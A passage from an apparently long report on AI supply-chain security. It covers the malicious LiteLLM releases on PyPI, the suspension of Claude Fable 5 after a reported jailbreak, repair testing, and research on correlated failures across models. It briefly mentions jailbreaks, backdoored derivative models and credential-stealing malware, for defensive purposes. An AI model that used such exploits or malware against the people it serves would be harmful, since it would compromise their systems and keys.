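eSecurity Planet's *One in Three AI Suppliers Has Critical Unpatched Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Black Kite, a company that rates suppliers' security, found critical unpatched flaws at 34.2% of 18,160 AI companies, or about 6,200. This much-quoted figure is a vendor's count of companies rather than products or copies, so it is weaker evidence about adoption than it seems and can't be turned into *u* in the reach formula. A company with one forgotten test server counts the same as one with a thousand faulty servers, and a flaw published yesterday counts the same as one from 2021.

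### The malicious LiteLLM release

Faster updates reduce exposure to known flaws, but the same channel also delivers any malicious version an attacker manages to publish. On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that stole passwords and access keys. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in LiteLLM's gateway. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, found that 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran automatically, so it endangered people who used only the library.

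LiteLLM's founders explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build process ran Trivy and always took its newest version. When attackers compromised Trivy, it could read LiteLLM's publishing passwords, because every step of the build shared one environment and the passwords were stored there permanently. The malware then spread to LiteLLM's own users through the same kind of automatic update.

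Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Dholakia and Jaffer say about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more convincing because PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or at most about 2,000 a minute, so 40 minutes would produce only about 80,000 downloads of all versions together. Dholakia and Jaffer themselves tell users to check anything they installed up to 16:00 UTC, which is the sensible period to use.

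LiteLLM's own account doesn't include the number of installations. The best measure of scale is PyPI's count of 119,000 downloads, but that isn't the number of machines affected. The damage could also extend well beyond those machines, because each stolen key might give an attacker access to a company's cloud account.

A customer's risk depended on how they got LiteLLM. The official Docker image of the gateway used pinned components and was not affected, nor were LiteLLM's hosted service and copies built from the public source code. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could still receive the malware if another package they used installed the newest version of LiteLLM.

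PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, say, three days. With that setting, nobody would have installed either malicious version. But the same wait would also delay the fix for a real flaw. For a million affected copies, it would add 3 million copy-days of exposure, about 7% of the 43 million in the example. That increase is modest in most cases, but three days can matter a great deal for a server on the internet, because attackers tried some newly published AI flaws on Sysdig's decoys within hours.

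Two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, therefore skip the cooldown for security updates by default. This helps only if the tool can identify a release as a security update, and Ollama's patch was not labeled as one. Cooldowns also depend on someone finding the malware before the wait ends. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, the first 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would be able to notice malware in that time, and detection would depend more on researchers who scan new packages.

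Pinning an old version also keeps out later fixes. Dholakia and Jaffer advised users to go back to 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later release once they had verified it. That was good advice at the time, but anyone who stayed on 1.82.6 would have missed the later repair for CVE-2026-59823. A temporary pin therefore needs a review date.

The project stopped all releases until March 30, when it published 1.83.0 from a rebuilt system. It now aims to run tests, security scans and publishing in separate environments, and to use publishing credentials that expire quickly, so a compromised scanner should have nothing useful to steal. Users who had run a malicious version had to install a clean one and replace every password and key on the machine, because the attackers' copies would still work after the update.

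### Withdrawing the product: Claude Fable 5

PyPI could stop people from installing the malicious versions but couldn't remove the copies they already had. The provider of a hosted model can withdraw it from every customer at once, which stops the exploit on that model but also ends all of the model's legitimate uses.

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, because of a US government order. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it removed access for everyone.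 Its other models stayed available.

The letter gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. Anthropic says the government imposed them because it had learned of the Amazon researchers' jailbreak. DW, the German broadcaster, also reports that the order followed the discovery of weaknesses that could allow misuse.

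Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later tested other models on the material in the Amazon report, which included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. All eight models that Anthropic named could reproduce the demonstration, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, withdrawing the model took little away from attackers, who could have used another one. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the letter includes no evidence from the government's side to compare with it.

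The Commerce Department withdrew the export controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exports no longer needed a licence. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, after about 19 days. Even a hosted model can reach users through other companies, and customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud still had to wait for access there, which Anthropic promised "as quickly as possible".

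The effect on customers depended largely on whether they had a substitute. GitHub (2026) apologised to users of its coding assistant, Copilot, and told them that other Claude models still worked. Cosmic, which hosts AI agents for its customers, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved every agent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. It reports no downtime, but that doesn't show that the agents did their work equally well. They stayed on Opus 4.8 after July 1 unless the customer switched them back.

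National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that the disruption most affected companies whose products automatically adopt the newest model. These companies resemble the LiteLLM users who always took the newest version. The suspension wouldn't have affected a product that had stayed on an older Claude model.

Withdrawal is easiest to justify when the expected harm is large compared with what users lose. In the earlier ranking example, a flaw in a chatbot with 5 million users caused $5,000 of expected harm a day, or a tenth of a cent per user. Withdrawing that chatbot would make sense only if the average user valued a day's access at less than that. A jailbreak that helps with hacking needs a different calculation, because most of its victims never used the model. One successful attack on a hospital could outweigh a great deal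 of inconvenience to programmers, so the decision depends on whether the model gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

### Verifying the repair in the product

A supplier who has repaired a component still has to check each product that contains it. A program that hasn't been restarted may still be running the old version after the new one is installed. A prebuilt image may contain a second, unrepaired copy of the library. The product may also use a part of the component that the repair didn't reach, as when operators kept vLLM's old engine after the project had made a safer one the default. The supplier should therefore get the version number from the running product, not from the project's list of dependencies.

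Confirming that the file is genuine is also worthwhile. Reviewing LiteLLM's public source code would have revealed nothing wrong in March, because the attackers had uploaded their packages directly to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaffer have since compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the source code and published fingerprints for them. LiteLLM's developers also sign new Docker images so users can check where an image came from. But a signature shows only that someone with the right key made the release. If attackers steal the signing key along with the publishing password, a malicious version will pass the check.

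The most direct way to test a repair is to repeat the exploit, using the same protocol that showed which products were vulnerable. The tester should run it on the unrepaired product first, because if it fails there too, its failure after the repair doesn't show that the repair worked. If the product has a filter, the component should also be tested separately, since the filter might be hiding a patch that doesn't work. The tester should also try variations on the exploit, because a filter trained on one technique may recognise little else.

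With a hosted model, testers also need to check which model replied. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a harmless reply doesn't show how Fable 5 would have responded. A Cosmic customer who tested an agent in late June would have been testing Opus 4.8 throughout.

The product also still has to work properly after the repair. For a chatbot, the supplier can send the same kinds of harmless requests to the old and new versions and compare how often each refuses. Detecting a small change takes many requests. If the refusal rate rises from 1% to 2%, a comparison of two separate random samples needs roughly 2,300 requests per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the chatbot receives a million harmless requests a day, that increase would mean 10,000 more refusals daily.

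The supplier should keep these tests and rerun them after every update. An automated build that starts from an old image can restore the faulty version, and a derivative's maker who builds the next release from the original parent will reintroduce the flaw.

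## Choosing between common components and variety

Repairing a shared component removes one flaw, but the products that contain it will also share the next flaw. Security specialists use the term "monoculture" for a group of products that depend on the same component or very similar ones. They have argued for more than twenty years about whether it is safer to break up monocultures or to keep them and maintain them well.

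### The argument against sharing

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the best-known case against monocultures, focusing on Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of US consumer sales in 2002. It distinguished spare capacity from variety. A backup generator protects a building against a random breakdown, but a second computer with the same flaw doesn't protect against an attack that can reach both. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread from one Windows computer to the next because the attackers had to guess so little about each new victim. Patches alone hadn't solved the problem, since the patch for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck.

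Geer and colleagues wanted governments to ensure that no operating system ran on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry. Their belief that this would remove the danger seems too optimistic. It would still be a disaster if half of a country's hospital computers failed together. An attacker could also combine exploits for two operating systems, since Nimda could already spread through any of five flaws. A trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings published the report, though it says the seven experts reached their conclusions independently.

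Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, explained why worms do more harm to popular products than to rare ones. Attackers prefer popular targets, and a worm that tries computers at random succeeds more often if most of them run the same product. Suppose each infected computer tries three others before its owner cleans it. If 90% of computers have the flaw, each infection causes 2.7 more and the worm spreads quickly. At 50%, each causes 1.5 and the worm still spreads. It dies out only if fewer than a third have the flaw. Jailbreaks and malicious model files don't usually copy themselves from product to product, so attackers' preference for popular targets matters more for most AI flaws.

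Later researchers applied the idea to ordinary mistakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than separate, less precise judgments would. For instance, two firms that rank job applicants with the same algorithm both want the same person, so one must settle for its second choice, whereas both may get their first choice if they rank applicants separately.

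Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, were more concerned about the applicants. Someone whom one algorithm wrongly rejects can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer uses the same algorithm. Peng and Garg (2024), as summarised in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), partly answered this concern. About as many people get jobs whether or not employers share an algorithm. When they do share one, applicants with offers tend to have several to choose from, so applicants can be better off on average, although those with no offers don't benefit.

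### The argument for sharing

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven experts behind the 2003 report, had become more doubtful of its argument by 2010. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and antivirus software. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, or about 1%. He also thought the original argument had played down the cost of variety. In his view, one operating system locked down by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff.

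RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) had made a similar objection, that a company adding a second operating system has to watch for flaws in both. Businesses seem to have agreed. About three years after the 2003 report, eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* found that they were betting variety would cost more than it returned. That may have been sensible for each company, but it doesn't show that variety was a bad idea overall, because when a company reduces an exploit's total reach by choosing an unpopular product, most of the benefit goes to others.

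The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider held a workshop on the plan in 2007. The resulting report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), distinguishes three kinds of attack. The last column of the table adds examples from AI software.

| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of using one standard setup | AI example |
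|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up the product | Helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully | LiteLLM gateways that still accept the example key |
| Technology | An error in the software itself | Hurts, because one exploit works everywhere | The Ollama memory flaw |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | Helps somewhat, because variety gives attackers more ways in | Cloud keys stolen from one server and used on others |

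The workshop supported the Air Force's plan because its members believed configuration mistakes were the most common way attackers got in, though they had no data to confirm it. The LiteLLM servers that accepted the default key are at least some evidence for this belief in the case of AI software.

*The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommends combining a monoculture with automated diversity. Everyone installs the same program, but each copy arranges its memory differently, so an exploit that depends on one arrangement usually fails on the others. Experts still have only one program to maintain. The Air Force report acknowledges that this protection works only some of the time and often turns a takeover into a crash, which is little help to a hospital that needs its computers running. Automated diversity also can't fix a badly designed standard that every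 copy follows. PGP-Guard, which secretly rescales a model's weights before a company adapts it, applies much the same idea to AI models.

Using common components can also protect people from badly maintained alternatives. A company that had picked Sarathi-Serve to avoid the common choices would still have had the ShadowMQ flaw in November 2025, long after Meta and NVIDIA had fixed theirs.

### Ten products and one cause

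If ten products each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures that year is 0.1 whether or not they share a component. But sharing a component greatly changes how those failures are distributed.

| | All ten share one cause | Ten independent causes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 1% | 9.6% |
| Chance that two or more fail | 1% | 0.4% |
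| Chance that all ten fail | 1% | 1 in 100 billion billion |

The 9.6% is 1 − 0.99^10, the chance that at least one of ten independent products fails if each has a 1% chance of failing. That is almost ten times the chance of failure with a single shared component, but many independent products almost never fail at once. Which arrangement is better depends on how the loss grows with the number of failures.

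| Loss | Expected loss a year, shared cause | Expected loss a year, independent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million for each failure | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $1 million × the square of the number of failures | $1 million | $109,000 |
| $1 million if anything fails, however many | $10,000 | $96,000 |

Variety is clearly better in the second row, where one failure costs $1 million and ten cost $100 million. Losses can rise this steeply when products normally serve as backups for each other. The hospital in the earlier example lost almost 12 times as much when it had no safe scheduling system to switch to.

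The third row describes ten products that share access to the same customer database. An attacker who breaks into any one of them can reach all the data, so each added product gives the attacker another chance. Geer and his critics disagreed largely because they had different rows in mind. Geer and colleagues worried about everything failing together, while RedMonk worried about the number of flaws that staff have to track.

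A shared component can still be the better choice in the second row if it is safe enough. Its chance of failure would have to fall from 1% to about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the chance for each independent product. Faster repair helps in the same way if losses also grow with each day of failure. A shared component that fails a third as often and takes a third as long to repair does almost exactly as well as ten independent ones. If each failure causes the same loss, as in the first row, any improvement in safety makes sharing the better choice.

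Real products are rarely identical or fully independent. If a fifth of each product's 1% risk comes from a cause that affects all ten, the expected loss in the second row is about $286,000, of which $200,000 comes from that cause. Reducing the risk from the common cause is therefore worth much more than making each product slightly more reliable.

The same is true of a single product with one fallback. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. If they share a fifth of their risk, the chance is about 0.2%, which is some twenty times higher but still five times lower than the 1% risk with no fallback. Schneier wrote that "two is little better than one", which may be true of slowing a worm but is too pessimistic for someone who needs a substitute.

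### Whether different suppliers fail independently

Bommasani and colleagues' component-sharing hypothesis is that AI systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model, will more often fail the same people. To test it, they divided the percentage of people whom every system failed by the percentage expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems each fail 10% of people, independence would leave 0.1% failed by all three. If the actual figure is 1%, the ratio is 10.

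Researchers trained simple models on census data and German credit records, giving the models either the same records or separate records from the same source. As predicted, models trained on the same records were generally more likely to fail the same people, although there were exceptions. The two groups had nearly identical error rates, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

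The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models adapted from CLIP, a general image model. The hypothesis predicts the opposite. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained from scratch all learned the peculiarities of one small dataset, while CLIP's much broader training kept the models adapted from it from doing the same.

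For text, the researchers built classifiers on the language model RoBERTa. Those that left its weights unchanged and trained only a final layer had the most failures in common, as predicted. But a method that kept 99.92% of the weights led to about the same level of common failure as retraining them all, so the proportion of shared weights doesn't reliably predict how much classifiers fail together. The text experiment can't show whether sharing RoBERTa did any harm, because it included no models built without RoBERTa and compared failure rates for men and women rather than for the same individuals.

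Commercial systems from different suppliers also tend to fail together. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine systems from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, using 1.7 million data points from 2020 to 2022. In every setting, the systems all succeeded or all failed more often than they would if their errors were independent. When one supplier's system improved, the improvement mostly benefited people whom the other systems already served well. A more accurate second supplier may therefore add less protection than its accuracy suggests.

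Kim and colleagues measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

More accurate models tended to make more similar errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on about 13 percentage points more of their errors than an average pair did. Coming from the same company added only about 2 points. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 7 points and sharing a basic design added 8, while the same difference in accuracy added 5. A buyer who chooses the two most accurate models will therefore probably get two that make similar mistakes, even if they come from different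 companies.

Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. The result doesn't prove a common origin, but it gives a buyer good reason to ask Google and Writer whether the models are related before relying on one as a fallback for the other.

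Researchers in 2026 have found more correlated errors but also questioned what they mean. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from both leaderboards (Garg had also worked on the original study). When they accounted for some questions being harder and some wrong answers more tempting, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

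That isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 models of one type, which appeared independent until the researchers added other types to the comparison. They couldn't tell which explanation was right for Helm. On Hugging Face, the remaining similarities were linked to the models' developers and families rather than their strengths in particular subjects, which suggests that common origins matter.

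Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose more independent models. They collected about 190,000 answers to open-ended questions from 38 models and compressed the answers in pairs, because answers that follow similar patterns take up less space together. They then tested the models on ten unrelated sets of questions and scored each pair's shared errors, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum. The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most distinct.

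A buyer could use this method on hosted models, since it needs only their answers. But even the most distinct pairs shared more errors than chance would explain, and the study didn't test whether choosing distinct pairs makes a product more reliable. Comparing the meaning of the answers didn't help, because the scores at the two extremes were nearly the same (0.141 and 0.139).

Forecasting experiments show how little extra models can add. If *N* forecasters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about this many independent forecasters:

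**Independent equivalent = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between agents that used the same model, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Together the ten were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, even though they come from three companies. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The second paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

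All of this is indirect evidence about exploits. Two models may choose the same wrong answer because the question is misleading, and that doesn't show whether the same jailbreak works on both. An attacker also picks inputs that ordinary tests don't contain. Many of the most serious flaws are outside the model, so two models with completely different errors are equally exposed to a flaw in vLLM if both run on it. The buyer still has to test the exploit on the fallback.

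### Choosing a fallback

A buyer should first decide which failure the fallback is for, then check that the main system and the fallback don't share the component that would cause it. The shop, which runs a derivative of Llama 3 on vLLM and uses LangChain to connect it to the chat page, has several options.

| Fallback | What it still shares | Helps with | Doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second server with the same setup | All the software and weights | A hardware breakdown | Any exploit that works on the first |
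| Another derivative of Llama 3 | Parent model, vLLM, LangChain, driver, chip | A backdoor planted in the first derivative | Jailbreaks that both inherited |
| A Qwen model on the same server | vLLM, LangChain, driver, chip | Some jailbreaks | A flaw in vLLM |
| The same weights on SGLang | Weights, LangChain, driver, chip, some copied code | Flaws in code that is only in vLLM | Jailbreaks, and flaws in the copied code |
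| Another company's hosted model | LangChain, and whatever the provider also uses | Flaws in the shop's own server | A flaw in LangChain |
| A menu of fixed answers | The chat page | Any flaw in a model or the software that runs it | A flaw in the chat page |

The options in the last two rows are probably the best value for a small shop. A hosted model replaces several layers at once and needs no second server. The menu does much less, but it shares almost nothing with the chatbot and costs little to maintain. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends checking AI systems with different methods, such as human review or fixed rules, instead of just adding more models.

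Using several products for the same layer makes less sense when there are few good alternatives. Bradner (2004) calculated that a company with ten unrelated operating systems would have only about 10% of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but doubted that anyone could find more than three. Buyers of inference software have little more choice, and some of the frameworks contain the same copied code. A company with only one engineer may do better to run one framework well.

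The supplier's name doesn't show what a fallback contains, so the buyer needs to ask:

- Which model is it derived from, and did its developer train it on another model's answers?
- Which inference software, cloud provider and type of chip does it use?
- Does the switch between the two products depend on a component they share?

If a company uses LiteLLM's gateway to switch between model providers, a flaw in the gateway can disable or expose both its first choice and its fallback. The company should have another way to reach its fallback, with a separate key stored elsewhere.

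A second supplier also brings its own flaws and upkeep. Suppose a product has a 5% chance each year of an outage that costs $200,000, or $20,000 if a fallback from a second supplier works. Maintaining the fallback costs $4,000 a year. It also adds a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost $150,000.

| | Fallback shares a fifth of the causes | Fallback shares half of the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving on outages | $7,200 | $4,500 |
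| Upkeep | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |
| Added risk of a break-in | −$1,500 | −$1,500 |
| Net benefit a year | $1,700 | −$1,000 |

These figures are invented, but they show that whether a fallback is worth the money depends on what it shares with the first choice. The buyer can lower the added risk by keeping the fallback switched off until it is needed, provided someone still patches it. Limiting what each product can access also helps. For example, a fallback that answers questions about opening hours doesn't need access to the order database.

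Finally, the buyer should practise the switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* describes a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an emergency, on the US government's dependence on a few technology suppliers. A discussion like this can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to order the switch. It can't reveal an expired key, so the company also needs a practical test:

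1. Save a set of ordinary customer requests and decide what counts as a good answer.
2. Update the fallback, then check its keys and spending limits.
3. Block the first choice on a test copy and, once that works, in the real product at a quiet time.
4. Time how long it takes before customers get answers again.
5. Compare the answers, refusals and use of tools with those of the first choice.
6. Switch back and check that no orders or conversations have been lost.

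The company should repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its model, and it should simulate different emergencies. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, customers could move to its other models, but they would have needed a different supplier if the order had covered all of Anthropic.

A successful rehearsal doesn't test whether the fallback could handle thousands of other companies switching to it on the same day. If a provider with 10 million users fails and its main rival has room for only 1 million more, the rival can't serve nine out of ten of those users. A buyer that can't tolerate an outage should therefore pay to reserve capacity with its second supplier, or keep a simpler fallback on its own machines.
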